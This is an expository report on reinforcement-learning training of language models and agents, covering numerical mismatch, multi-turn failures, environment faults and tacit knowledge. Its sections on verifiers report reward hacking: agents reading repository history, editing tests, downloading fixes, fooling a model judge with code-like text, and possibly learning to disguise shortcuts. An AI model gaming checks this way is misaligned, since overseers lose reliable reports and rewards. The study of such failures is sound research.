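Suppose T is 10,000 and the training engine gives every token a log-probability 0.001 lower than the inference engine does, a change that would turn a probability of 0.5 into 0.4995. The gaps add up to 10, and e¹⁰ is about 22,000, so the training engine assigns the whole rollout a probability about 22,000 times lower. Now suppose the errors are ten times larger, at 0.01, but independent and equally likely to be positive or negative. Their sum has a standard deviation of only 0.01 × √10,000 = 1, so the two engines typically agree to within a factor of about three. Whether the errors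 go mostly in one direction therefore matters most, and a chart of their average size would not show this. Some bias is unavoidable, because the tokens were sampled from the inference engine, which therefore tends to give them slightly higher probabilities on average.

The damage can also come from very few tokens. *LongCat-Next* (2026) describes collapses that a single token could trigger. That token had a probability above 0.4 in one engine and about 0.01 in the other, while the probabilities of the remaining tokens differed by about 0.001. In the sum above, that token contributes about 3.7, as much as 3,700 tokens with a gap of 0.001 each.

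The reward in such a run rises and then falls, but many other faults produce the same pattern, so it was hard to be sure that the mismatch was to blame. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) settles this for the cases it covers by using VeXact, an inference engine whose probabilities match the training engine's exactly. With an ordinary inference engine, a 30-billion-parameter model began to fail after step 280, and its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255. With VeXact as the only difference, the reward kept rising and reached 0.753. Nearly all of these experiments concern mathematics, so the size of the effect in agent tasks is less certain.

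Several teams had already published corrections by then. *QaRL* (2026) describes two of them. One multiplies each token's contribution by the ratio of the two engines' probabilities, up to a cap. The other discards rollouts whose ratio is too large. In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) propose a simpler correction, switching from BF16 to FP16, which takes a few lines of code. Both are 16-bit formats for storing numbers. Most developers use BF16, which covers a huge range but rounds coarsely; the next number it can represent above 1 is about 1.0078. The older FP16 has a smaller range but finer steps, and its next number above 1 is about 1.00098.

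To compare the remedies, Qi and colleagues collected 1,460 mathematics problems that a small model solved between 20 and 80 percent of the time, so a sound method should eventually get nearly all of them right. GRPO in BF16 peaked at 73 percent accuracy in one framework and 84 percent in another, then collapsed. The capped correction reached 82 and 88 percent before it also collapsed. Discarding rollouts kept training stable, but accuracy reached only 95 percent, compared with 99 percent for FP16.

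Open frameworks had paired separate engines since 2024. The company MiniMax tried a partial remedy in June 2025, more thorough diagnoses followed that summer and autumn, and the FP16 paper appeared in October. Outsiders therefore trained models for roughly a year without a good public account of one of the main things that could go wrong.

The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks called experts and a router that picks a few of them for each token. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that because the router makes a discrete choice, a small numerical difference can change which experts process a token. The training and inference engines then effectively run different models.

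Researchers fixed this problem in stages. In July 2025, a method called routing replay recorded the training engine's choice of experts and reused it during the updates, which dealt with changes in the router as the model learned. But as *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) explains, the method did not address the difference between the engines, because the recording began only after the rollout was complete. The new version, from October, recorded the inference engine's choices instead. In December, *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) set out which problem each version addresses. In June 2026, *PR2* (2026) identified that the recorded choices also go out of date as the router changes. Someone who had followed the best published advice in July 2025 would have needed to revise it twice within a year.

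### Failures that come with many turns

An agent may act, read the result and act again dozens of times, so the rollout and the update have more opportunities to diverge than when a model writes one response to a mathematics problem.

One problem comes from the length of the history. When an agent's record of commands and results grows too long, the software may shorten or summarize it before the model writes its next action. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) observe in *RTPO* that training commonly computes the probabilities for that action from the full history instead. The probabilities then differ between the two stages because they are based on different text, and reducing rounding error cannot fix this. The symptom is a model that learns short tasks but gets worse as the number of turns grows.

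Li, Cao and colleagues measured the average ratio between the training-stage and rollout-stage probabilities, which should be 1. On question-answering tasks with a search tool, the ratio under GRPO started near 0.80 and had reached only 0.83 after 14 steps. A ratio of 0.80 corresponds to a gap of about 0.22 in log-probability per token, more than 200 times the steady gap in the worked example. The fix is to save exactly what the model read at each turn and use the same text for the update. This seems obvious once someone has pointed it out, but developers had been applying GRPO to multi-turn agents since 2025, about a year before this analysis. Some teams may well have noticed the problem earlier without reporting it.

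Another problem is that some attempts finish in seconds and others take much longer. To avoid waiting, developers often train asynchronously, updating the model on whatever has arrived. By the time a long rollout is ready, the model that produced it is several versions old. Multiplying the probability ratios over all the tokens corrects for this in theory, but for a long rollout the product varies too much to be useful. In *RTPO*, the system returns to a saved point in the task and has the current model write the rest again. This raised the number of correct answers from 24 to 30 out of 103 on one benchmark and from 8 to 15 out of 100 on another, but made almost no difference on a third with 2,096 questions. The first two gains are modest and come from small samples, and the method works only when the environment can restore an earlier state.

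Staleness was already a known problem. Qi and colleagues trace the idea of capped corrections to 2018 work on distributed reinforcement learning. Familiarity with staleness may have helped to hide the rounding problem, since both produce rollouts that don't quite match the current model. A team could reasonably assume that its existing safeguards against old rollouts also covered the gap between the engines. According to September 2026 work cited in *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch*, one such safeguard, the limit on probability changes, helps against staleness but fails against numerical mismatch.

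Researchers have named two further failures. Zihan Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RAGEN*, describe an "echo trap", in which an agent keeps repeating a style of reasoning that once earned reward. Its attempts at a task become alike, as do their scores, and the updates then turn erratic. Wang and colleagues respond by training mainly on tasks where the outcomes still vary. Xue and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleTIR*, describe "void turns", in which the model produces neither a usable piece of code nor a final answer. They attribute these to tool output unlike anything the model would write itself, which pushes the model toward improbable tokens. These tokens accumulate over the turns and make the updates destructively large. Xue and colleagues drop every rollout that contains a void turn. Both explanations appeared within months of the first wave of open work on multi-turn training.

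### Disputes over which tricks matter

A newcomer could learn all these remedies and still not know which to use. After switching to FP16, Qi and colleagues found almost no difference between the algorithms they compared. This suggests that much of the earlier work on algorithms had been compensating for rounding errors.

The changes in *DAPO* may still have been necessary. Qi and colleagues' test contains only problems of intermediate difficulty, so replacing tasks that the model always or never solves, which added eight points in *DAPO*, could hardly have helped there. Their "vanilla" GRPO also already includes the 28 percent limit from *DAPO* and a variant of the formula that removes a length bias. A reader who looked only at the names in the two papers would miss that "GRPO" now referred to a noticeably better algorithm than the plain GRPO with which Yu and colleagues had scored 30 percent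 seven months earlier.

As of September 2026, researchers also disagreed about where the mismatch arises and how to correct it. Qi and colleagues trace it to the number format. *Beyond Precision* (2026) argues that it is not a fixed numerical error, because it changes during training, and proposes a different learning rate schedule. These positions are partly compatible, since Qi and colleagues also saw the gap grow before each collapse and suspected that the optimization was driving it. In the VeXact experiments, combining capping and discarding came close to the results with no mismatch, but only with well-chosen thresholds. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* notes that a correction for one token leaves the preceding text uncorrected, even though the inference engine wrote that too.

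The choice of algorithm seems to matter a great deal for multi-turn tasks. Wang and Ammanabrolu compared GRPO with PPO, which trains a second model, called a critic, to estimate how well an attempt is going. They also tested RLOO, which compares each attempt with the average of the others. On the harder of two text-adventure tasks, a 7-billion-parameter model began at 28 percent and reached 72 percent with PPO, 47 with RLOO and 36 with GRPO. A 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 59 percent with PPO and ended at or near zero with the other two.

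The paper's advice doesn't fit these numbers well. The introduction attributes the gains to the multi-turn set-up, not the choice of algorithm. The conclusion recommends PPO and GRPO over RLOO, although RLOO beat GRPO in three of their four comparisons. Readers who followed the recommendation without studying the results could easily pick the weaker algorithm.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Turn-PPO*, also found PPO more stable than GRPO. On a simulated shopping site and a box-pushing puzzle, their GRPO runs often collapsed abruptly, especially with a model that reasons at length, and variants of GRPO did not fix this. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that algorithms hardly differ once the rounding is right. Perhaps a critic is more useful when success depends on a long series of actions than when the model gives a single answer. Or mismatch may have partly caused some of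 the multi-turn failures. Comparing the algorithms on multi-turn tasks with the mismatch removed would help to decide between these explanations.

Another weakness of most of these experiments is that they rely on Qwen models. The best-known warning comes from *Spurious Rewards* (2025), in which Rulin Shao and colleagues trained a Qwen mathematics model with random rewards. Its score on a standard test rose by about 21 points, compared with about 29 for correct rewards. Random rewards often did nothing for Llama and OLMo models. Apparently the training brought out habits that Qwen models already had. A team that had tuned its recipe on Qwen could thus credit its training method for gains that came mostly from the starting model, and it would discover the mistake only by trying another model family.

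The numerical fixes transfer better between model families. Qi and colleagues trained a Llama-derived model that became unstable after about 150 steps in BF16 but trained smoothly in FP16. VeXact also stabilized a small Llama model. This makes sense because rounding errors come from the software and the number format, which the model families share, whereas the gains from rewards and tasks depend on what a model has already learned.

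Even within the Qwen family, a starting point that looks helpful can harm training. Wang and Ammanabrolu first trained models on worked examples from one simulated world, then applied reinforcement learning in another. The runs quickly collapsed, probably because habits from the first world conflicted with what the second required. Worked examples from the right world greatly reduced the amount of practice needed. On the easier task, training on 60 examples and then 400 practice episodes gave 85 percent success, compared with 88 percent after 5,000 episodes without any examples.

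### Secret, unrecognized or tacit?

Collins's five reasons why knowledge fails to pass between laboratories help to sort these cases. Concealment covers whatever DeepSeek knew and left out.

The shortened histories fit the category of mismatched salience. An engineer who trims an agent's history is trying to save memory and may not think of the trimming as part of the learning algorithm. A paper about the algorithm is therefore unlikely to mention it, and a reader has no reason to ask about it. The number format is a similar case, because almost everybody used BF16 and it hardly seemed like a choice.

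The rounding mismatch itself went unrecognized. In BF16, GRPO reached 84 percent in a framework called Oat and 73 percent in VeRL. Qi and colleagues think this is likely because the two frameworks use different software to spread the work over many processors. Someone who happened to use Oat would have had better runs than a colleague using VeRL and might well have credited their own settings. This closely parallels the sapphire experiments, in which the Moscow physicists used silk thread without knowing that it mattered.

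Ostensive knowledge, which people convey by showing, could include what a healthy training chart looks like. Readers can learn some of this from published charts. None of these papers documents a clear case of uncognized knowledge, which people use without knowing how they do so. However, this kind of knowledge would also be the least likely to appear in a paper.

One objection to calling any of this tacit is that a trick a team could publish within months was either secret or not yet known, and was never hard to write down. MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition could still cover the tricks that weren't yet known, because it includes knowledge that nobody has formulated yet, but by that standard every undiscovered fact would be tacit knowledge.

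A better test is whether a visit to a skilled team would have helped before anyone published the answer. A visit would have helped with the details that DeepSeek omitted, if the hosts were willing to talk. It would have helped with the rounding mismatch only if the hosts happened to use a more stable set-up and the visitor copied it. If every team had the same problem, no one had any know-how to pass on. Such shared ignorance slows leaders and newcomers alike until somebody publishes the answer.

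On this test, the objection is right about most of the named tricks. They stayed secret or unknown for roughly two months to a year. A newcomer can now read about all of them in an afternoon, and [frameworks already include many as settings]. But the objection doesn't account for the skill of finding what is wrong with a particular run.

### What is left to judgment

A falling reward may come from any of the faults above, a learning rate that is too high, or a faulty verifier. The published fixes are of little use until someone has worked out the cause.

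Yu and colleagues judge whether a run is deteriorating by the length of the model's responses and its accuracy on held-out problems. They warn that length can stagnate or even decline for long periods, and that the final reward on the training problems often correlates little with accuracy on new ones. They also advise keeping entropy within an appropriate range, ideally rising slowly, because too little means the model has stopped exploring and too much tends to come with gibberish. This advice is useful, but they don't specify how long a decline in length can last before it is a bad sign, or what range of entropy is appropriate. Both probably vary with the model and the task, so a reader has to learn to judge them by watching runs.

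Experienced practitioners can also watch the wrong measures. One GRPO run in *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* used a common method that recomputes the probabilities in the training engine. For the first 700 steps, the standard measures of how far each update moved the model stayed nearly flat and close to those of a healthy run, even though the reward was already falling. The updates had developed a systematic bias, which appeared only when the analysis separated tokens from good and bad attempts. Qi and colleagues found that the gap between the training and inference engines was a more helpful signal, because it grew before every collapse they saw. Knowing to look at that gap used to take insight, but now people can plot it with the other measures.

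Deciding when to stop is harder to reduce to a rule. In the same GRPO run, the training reward fell from about 0.87 to about 0.40 during the first 650 steps. It then partly recovered, dropped again after step 1,610 and was close to zero by step 1,665. At step 650, someone had to choose whether to abandon the run or pay to continue it, and for a while the recovery would have made continuing look right. But reward also dips in healthy runs, so a team that stopped at every dip would rarely finish one.

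Some of the skill of choosing what to check first has already become a procedure. One example is Qi and colleagues' set of problems that the model already solves some of the time. If a method can't master these, the fault probably lies in the method or the software rather than in the difficulty of the data. Switching the number format is another easy check. An expert's advantage may come largely from knowing a few dozen tests like these and trying the most likely ones first, which a patient author could write down. Researchers could measure how much more expertise involves by giving the same failing runs to experienced and inexperienced engineers and comparing how long each group takes to find the cause.

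Beginners can also get a lot of practice. Qi and colleagues ran their main comparison on a single machine with eight processors, and the GRPO run that failed at step 1,665 needed no more than that. At this scale, a newcomer with a modest budget can learn from many failed runs, which nuclear weapons designers never could. But beginners can't learn everything from small runs. A small model without experts has no router to go wrong, and short tasks leave little room for errors to accumulate. The VeXact experiment with a mixture-of-experts model took 64 processors, and anyone who wants to learn from failures in much larger models has to pay for the runs that fail.

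## Why are training environments and rewards hard to build from a description?

Some training runs fail because of faults in the environment, not in the algorithm or its numerical details. When engineers at Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, trained an early version of their coding agent, runs crashed or the reward rose very slowly. According to their *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), they first blamed the algorithm and spent considerable effort tuning settings and trying variants. They then audited a sample of rollouts and found that about 16 percent contained at least one failure caused by the sandbox, the isolated computer system in which the model's commands run. In the worst cases, after a single error the model received only blank output for about the next 40 steps. Repairs reduced the error rate to below 2 percent, and training collapsed about a tenth as often. The engineers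 also changed other things for the new version, so the repairs may not explain the whole improvement.

### The parts of a coding environment

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from real open-source projects. One of them concerns pylint, a program that checks Python code and includes a tool for drawing diagrams of it. A user complained that the tool ignored type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The developers fixed this, and the task is based on their fix.

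Training a model on such a task requires several parts, any of which can be faulty. An engineer needs the task text (here, the user's complaint) and a sandbox containing the project as it stood before the fix. The model needs tools for reading files, editing them and running commands. The engineer needs hidden tests, some of which fail before the fix and should pass after it, while others already pass and should keep passing. The engineer also sets limits on time and steps, and writes a rule that turns the test results into a reward.

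In the pylint task, the text and the tests don't match. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the developers' fix added a function called get_annotation, which the tests import by name even though it doesn't appear in the task text. A model can solve the user's problem another way and still get zero reward, the same as for a wrong answer, because the tests stop with an import error before they check anything. But an engineer who opened a few failed rollouts would see different solutions ending in the same error message, which suggests a fault in the tests.

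Tests can also be flaky, meaning that they sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same code. *CodeMidas* (2026) describes running every task in six fresh sandboxes, two with the starting code and four with a known solution. This catches most tests that fail half the time. But a test that wrongly fails in one run out of ten has about a 66 percent chance (0.9⁴) of passing all four runs with the solution, so the task will probably be kept.

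The sandbox is difficult to set up because every project needs its own supporting software. Kuaishou's engineers gave this job to an AI agent, which succeeded for 16.5 percent of projects at first and 57.2 percent once it had templates and a library of earlier successes. They accept an environment only if more than 90 percent of the expected tests load and the results are repeatable. An error-free test command isn't enough, because the command can finish without running the intended tests.

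A working sandbox may also contain the answer. If the project comes with its full version history, the model can look up the developers' later fix. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the task or verifier instead of doing the task as intended. In *LEGO-RL*, a training framework from Huawei and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) reported rates of 4.6 to 20.5 percent for reading the history, 2.4 to 19.4 percent for editing test files and 1.9 percent for downloading the fix, before they added defenses. These shortcuts are fairly easy to spot because the rollout shows the model's commands. Du and colleagues also found that in about 2.5 percent of the tasks they inspected, the grading script itself applied the developers' fix, so the reward did not depend on what the model had done.

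Tools cause subtler problems. A small program called a parser recognizes commands in the model's text and passes them on. In one of Du and colleagues' runs, all 1,024 attempts ended after a single turn because the parser didn't suit the model's format. In another run, attempts also shrank to about one turn, but there the model had deteriorated and was writing commands into its prose instead of calling the tool. A chart of attempt length would not distinguish these faults, but reading a single attempt might.

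Time limits on grading are hard to set because a few attempts take far longer to grade than the rest. Across 3,699 attempts that Du and colleagues timed, grading took a median of about 4 seconds, but more than 15 minutes for the slowest 1 percent. A one-minute limit is about 15 times the median, but it would still cut off at least that slowest 1 percent.

If the software scores an infrastructure error as a failure, the model is penalized for an error it didn't cause. Kuaishou's engineers had a bug that corrupted the verifier's output for 6 to 7 percent of samples. Suppose such a bug flips 6 percent of rewards at random on a task the model solves in 5 of 100 attempts. On average, 5.7 failed attempts and 4.7 successful ones would then earn a reward. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) tested a related kind of noise by making tools fail at random while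 a small model trained. Mild noise did little harm, but a failure rate of 10 percent clearly made the model worse.

Du and colleagues discarded the attempts that the infrastructure spoiled, which made up 2.4 to 7.1 percent of the total, depending on the agent software. Doing this requires someone to decide what caused each failure. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes an infinite loop and runs out of time. The model caused this failure, so discarding the attempt would make the model look better than it is. The paper acknowledges that its researchers know of no exact way to separate model failures from infrastructure failures when an agent runs arbitrary code inside the environment.

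Even sound tasks are often too easy or too hard to teach the model anything. Du and colleagues screened their pool by having a model attempt each task four times. The screening model never solved 72.7 percent of the tasks and always solved 13.4 percent, so it solved only about one in seven some of the time. Training on 951 tasks from the screened set improved the model, but training on 951 random tasks from the unscreened pool did not. With one type of agent software, the share of task groups in which every attempt got the same reward also rose during training, from 44.7 percent in the first pass through the tasks to 51.4 percent in the last.

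### A hole in the verifier

Suppose a model attempts a task 100 times. Five attempts solve it, ten exploit a flaw in the verifier, and 85 fail. The verifier rewards both the solutions and the exploits, so under GRPO each of those 15 attempts has an advantage of √(0.85/0.15), or about +2.38. Because twice as many attempts exploit the flaw, exploiting it gets twice as much total reinforcement as solving the task.

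If training then made both kinds of rewarded attempt six times as common, 30 of the next 100 attempts would solve the task and 60 would use the exploit. The share of attempts earning reward would rise from 15 to 90 percent, while the share solving the task would rise only from 5 to 30 percent. Exploits could easily make up an even larger share of rewarded attempts, because an exploit that works on many tasks earns reward more often than a fix that suits only one.

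Smaller groups have a similar problem. If the model makes attempts in groups of eight with the same odds, about 39 percent of groups will contain an exploit and no real solution. In those groups, training encourages only the exploit and makes legitimate attempts that nearly succeed less likely. Only about 16 percent of groups will contain a real solution and no exploit.

An engineer can find the hole by reading rollouts with high scores, but it's tempting to skip this when a run seems to be going well. Finding every hole in advance is also hard. *Gaia2* (2026) describes a verifier that relied partly on a language model as judge. During training, an agent learned to fill its answers with increasingly complicated code-like text, which led the judge to pass wrong answers. Adding a check on style stopped this. *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (2026) argues that some weaknesses surface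 only as the model improves, so checks before training miss them. It proposes repairing environments during training, and warns that punishing suspicious attempts can teach a model to disguise its shortcuts while the hole stays open. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes a similar cycle of auditing rollouts and adding restrictions when the audits catch a trick.

### What audits found

Experienced engineers often miss these faults even when they are looking for them. To create SWE-bench Verified in 2024, OpenAI had each of 1,699 problems from an earlier set reviewed independently by three expert software engineers, and kept 500. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these, which its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found flaws in at least 59.4 percent of the 138. In 35.5 percent, the tests required particular details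 of the solution, as in the pylint task. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for things that the problem text did not mention. The remaining flawed problems had other faults.

The 59.4 percent covers only the problems OpenAI audited, which it picked because a strong model often failed them. Such problems are more likely to have bad tests. The flawed problems it found make up about 16 percent of the full 500, and there may be more among those it did not audit. OpenAI has some interest in blaming its models' failures on the tests, but it published examples that others can check.

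OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer set of tasks, but withdrew the recommendation later in 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the 731 public tasks are broken. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, identified 200 broken tasks, while human reviewers, five to a task, identified 249. The two reviews sometimes disagreed about what was wrong. For example, the human reviewers chose tests that check too little as the main fault in 9.4 percent of all tasks, compared with 4.1 percent in the review that used AI agents.

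Both are evaluation sets, but the lesson also applies to training sets, because developers often build training tasks in the same way, from a change that a project accepted and the tests that came with it. OpenAI points out that programmers write such tests to check one particular change, not to recognize every valid solution. Training sets are also usually larger, so each task probably gets less attention. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined 873 rollouts from the training data of an open coding model. In 19.4 percent of them, the model's code passed the tests but behaved differently from the real fix in a situation that the task text described.

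However, the faults that matter most in training differ from those that matter most in evaluation. Training reinforces any wrong solutions that a test accepts, whereas a test that rejects every correct solution only wastes computation, because all attempts score zero. Overly strict tests, the most common fault in SWE-bench Verified, are therefore usually less harmful in training than lenient ones, unless the model has already seen the original fix. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 could recall, from a project's release notes, a name that the tests required but the task text didn't state, and training on a task like that would reward memory.

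### Choosing what to reward

An engineer with sound tests still has to decide how to turn the results into a reward. Wang and Ammanabrolu compared an all-or-nothing reward with one proportional to the share of tests passed, using an 8-billion-parameter model on programming tasks. The all-or-nothing reward left the score almost unchanged at 4.2 percent, while the proportional reward raised it to 22 percent. They conclude that fine-grained rewards are essential for complex tasks. But the evaluation set was small, and the score was the share of tests passed, which is the same quantity the proportional reward trained the model to increase.

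Later work is hard to reconcile with such a general rule. Du and colleagues used an all-or-nothing reward to train a 35-billion-parameter model, and its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 64.0 to 70.4 percent with one type of agent software, though the benchmark's flaws affect both scores. *Explore More, Drift Less* claims in its subtitle that rewarding only the outcome can be enough for long tasks. The findings probably differ because a weak model almost never passes every test and so is rarely rewarded, whereas Du and colleagues had a stronger model and chose tasks that a comparable one solved some of the time. If so, the right reward depends on the model and the tasks, and anyone who follows the 2025 advice with a stronger model may be adding unnecessary complexity.

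Rewarding intermediate steps can help or hurt training. In a text adventure game, Wang and Ammanabrolu gave rewards about every ten steps, every three steps or nearly every step. The model's success rate was 29 percent before training. Training with the PPO algorithm raised it to 41 percent with the least frequent rewards and 58 percent with the most frequent, but left it at 29 percent with rewards every three steps. With another algorithm, RLOO, the rates were 35, 55 and 55 percent, from least to most frequent rewards. Unless the dip under PPO is noise, it would have been hard to predict from a description of the game. Wang and Ammanabrolu warn that poorly designed intermediate rewards can misguide the agent.

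*KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* describes a more elaborate scheme. Passing all the tests earns the largest reward. Penalties discourage garbled text, repeated tool calls and leftover temporary files, and a failed attempt can earn partial credit for passing some tests or finding the right files. The credit for finding files shows how much thought even a small reward needs. If it depended only on how many of the relevant files the model opened, the model could earn full credit by opening everything. The engineers therefore used a formula that combines precision P (the share of opened files that are relevant) with recall R (the share of relevant files that the model opened):

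F₂ = 5PR ÷ (4P + R)

If two files matter and the model opens both along with eighteen others, it scores 0.36. If it opens one of the two and nothing else, it scores 0.56. Anyone who adopts the scheme still has to decide how much this score should count relative to solving the task.

A language model can grade the agent's work where no good tests exist. In Wang and Ammanabrolu's experiment, two such graders raised the score to only 7.2 and 9.3 percent, compared with 22 percent from real tests. Kuaishou's engineers use a model to judge what tests can't measure, such as whether the agent reproduced a bug before trying to fix it. They read failed rollouts by hand and turned the recurring mistakes into a list of criteria. An ordinary model did not apply the list strictly enough, so they trained a judge on human-annotated examples. Others can copy the published criteria, but for a different kind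 of task they would have to repeat much of the work of reading failed rollouts.

### Who builds environments, and at what cost

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people for the research institute Epoch AI in early 2026, at companies that build environments or train models with them. Interviewees consistently said that resistance to reward hacking was the most important mark of quality, and a founder said it took "many many iterations". Several wanted the model to succeed in at least 2 or 3 percent of attempts, and one suggested dropping a task once the success rate reached about 70 percent. The main bottleneck was maintaining quality while producing more tasks. A researcher at an AI company complained that many vendors sell buggy copies of websites that are useless for training.

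Most interviewees who discussed prices put them at $200 to $2,000 per task, with $20,000 possible but rare. At the usual prices, a set of 2,699 tasks, the number that Du and colleagues selected and released for free, would cost about $540,000 to $5.4 million. Copies of commercial software are also expensive. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) puts a simple website replica at about $20,000, and one of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned about $300,000 for a good copy of the messaging program Slack.

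Vendors argue that quality is worth paying for. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) wrote *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* for Mechanize, which sells environments. They estimated that developers would soon spend $480 on computation each time they trained on a task, based on 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens at $15 per million tokens. Training on the task five times would cost $2,400, so a cheap, uninformative task would waste more money than it saved. The arithmetic is reasonable, but it doesn't follow that people must build good tasks by hand. Kuaishou's automated process produced more than 100,000 environments in 12 programming languages. Automation also produces waste, though. Du and colleagues kept 7 percent of their 36,884 automatically built candidates.

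Demand seems to be growing quickly. An executive at Scale AI, another vendor, said in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) that reinforcement learning made up more than half of the company's training work, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier.

### Which of this could be tacit?

When people say environments are scarce, they may mean that few people can debug them, that few people know the field the tasks come from, or that the companies with good environments won't share them. Only the first two reasons can involve tacit knowledge.

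A finished environment is a collection of files. If its owner withholds it, it is secret rather than tacit, and outsiders may be able to buy it. According to Kourabi and Patel, more than 35 companies sell environments, and most of the builders they name keep their products closed and supply them under exclusive contracts. Barber and Denain heard that exclusivity makes a deal four to five times more expensive. Some AI developers build their own environments, partly to keep their training priorities confidential. These barriers depend on money and commercial choices, and may not last long. For example, Kourabi and Patel believe that the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai bought environments from an American supplier. Open libraries of environments also exist.

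Debugging is a better candidate for tacit knowledge. A visit from someone who had seen similar failures might have saved Kuaishou's engineers weeks or even months of tuning the wrong thing. But the visitor's most useful advice would have been to read the rollouts before changing the algorithm, and that fits in one sentence. Du and colleagues have also published a table of common faults and defenses. It's harder to write down how to recognize a fault that isn't on anyone's list, or how to decide whether an odd but successful rollout is a trick or just an unusual solution. The disagreements among OpenAI's reviewers suggest that even experienced people don't always agree on such questions.

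Creating tasks requires knowledge of the field, because someone has to choose realistic tasks and notice when a plausible answer is wrong. A founder told Barber and Denain that domain knowledge and prompting skill matter more for this work than machine learning skill. Specialists often don't know how a model might cheat, and the engineers who do know may miss a mistake a specialist would see immediately. Weapons programs similarly had to combine knowledge from several specialties. Another founder said that finding experts was fairly easy, but the hard part was managing them and checking their work.

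It is unclear how often a group with a harmful purpose would need environments from its own field. It wouldn't need any if skills carried over completely from ordinary tasks. Wang and Ammanabrolu trained a model on one type of household task in a text simulation, and its success rate across all six types rose by 12 percentage points. Training on four types raised it by 33 points. Scale AI's executive told Kantrowitz that some generalization happens but has "fundamental limitations", though his company would sell fewer environments without those limitations.

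Success is easier to check in some hazardous fields than in others. If a computer can run and test the result, as with most software, the verifier needs little specialist judgment beyond what the tests contain. If success shows only in the physical world, the developer needs either slow, expensive experiments or an expert who can judge an answer without them. A group without such an expert could still write a verifier and watch the reward rise, but it would have no good way to tell whether the agent had learned the task or only how to satisfy the verifier.

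## What does open training code pass on, and what does it leave out?

Some work that once depended on a particular person's skill can now be done with equipment that anyone can buy. Dennis gives two examples from laboratory science. In the 1930s, physicists often couldn't build a cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, without a student of its inventor, Ernest Lawrence, although Lawrence's group at Berkeley had published many papers about it. Even Merle Tuve, one of the outstanding experimenters of the decade, brought in a Berkeley graduate to make sure that his would work. Companies can now buy a particle accelerator for making computer chips. Dennis's second example is PCR, a method of copying DNA. At first each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands" who could get the reaction to work. Laboratories now buy a PCR machine, and new staff only have to learn how to use it.

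Cowan, David and Foray (2000) offer a general economic explanation for such changes in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*. On their view, much of what people call tacit is knowledge that nobody has yet found worth writing down, because writing takes time and the benefit is small or goes to somebody else. If so, people write more of it down when writing becomes easier or more people want the result.

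This reasoning suits training software well, because one engineer can spend a few weeks building a fix into a framework and thousands of people can then use it. By the same reasoning, teams will probably not write down knowledge that helps only them or would mostly help their competitors.

*Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge* recounts an objection by Duguid (2005) that even if instructions include guidance on how to use them, a reader may need a further "codebook" to make sense of the guidance, and perhaps another to make sense of that codebook. Software partly avoids this problem, because a computer can execute code without understanding it. But somebody still has to choose the settings and interpret the results.

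### What a framework contains

verl, the framework that Wang and Ammanabrolu extended, had about ten reinforcement learning algorithms built in by version 0.9.1. Users can choose among three inference engines for generating rollouts and several engines for training. The reward can come from a program or from another model, and the model in training can call tools over many turns. verl also connects to the usual services for recording and charting a run. The documentation for verl includes an example of a sandbox, instructions for monitoring rollouts, and a way to make runs exactly repeatable. The notes for version 0.8.0 of verl mention support for training agents that write code, search for information or operate graphical interfaces.

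Users also get several of the remedies from recent papers. The code for *DAPO* has been in verl's collection of recipes since March 2025, so users can apply its techniques without writing the code themselves. In May 2026, verl's developers released VeXact, the inference engine that removes the training-inference mismatch.

TRL, a library from the company Hugging Face, covers even more methods. *TRL v1.0* (2026) counts more than 75, though many of them don't involve reinforcement learning. The *TRL documentation* gives settings based on individual papers. For DeepSeek's R1 work, it provides a short block of code with 16 attempts per task and responses of up to 32,768 tokens. The reader supplies the data and reward functions and starts the run. The block can contain only what DeepSeek published.

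In March 2026, Hugging Face compared its own product, TRL, with eight competing systems. The table below gives Hugging Face's assessments of TRL and four of the others.

| System | Built-in reinforcement learning | Support for agent environments | Burden of running it | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRL | PPO, GRPO, RLOO and others | Yes | Low; one processor is enough | Several machines, with some limits |
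| OpenRLHF | PPO, GRPO, RLOO, REINFORCE++ | Yes | High | Large |
| verl | The same four, DAPO and others | Yes | Very high | Tested at 671 billion parameters |
| PRIME-RL | An asynchronous form of GRPO | Partial; tied to one company's library | High | Large clusters |
| Tinker | None; the user programs it | None; the user programs it | Low; a hosted service | Large models |

The systems that handle the largest models tend to be the hardest to run, except for Tinker, whose operator runs the machines. A newcomer can start quickly with TRL on a small model, but may need different software and skills to train a much larger one.

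TRL had about 3 million downloads a month in early 2026, compared with about 100,000 for verl. Hugging Face counts more than 130,000 public models trained with TRL. The code is clearly in wide use, but automated installations inflate the download figures, and many of those models probably went through simpler kinds of training.

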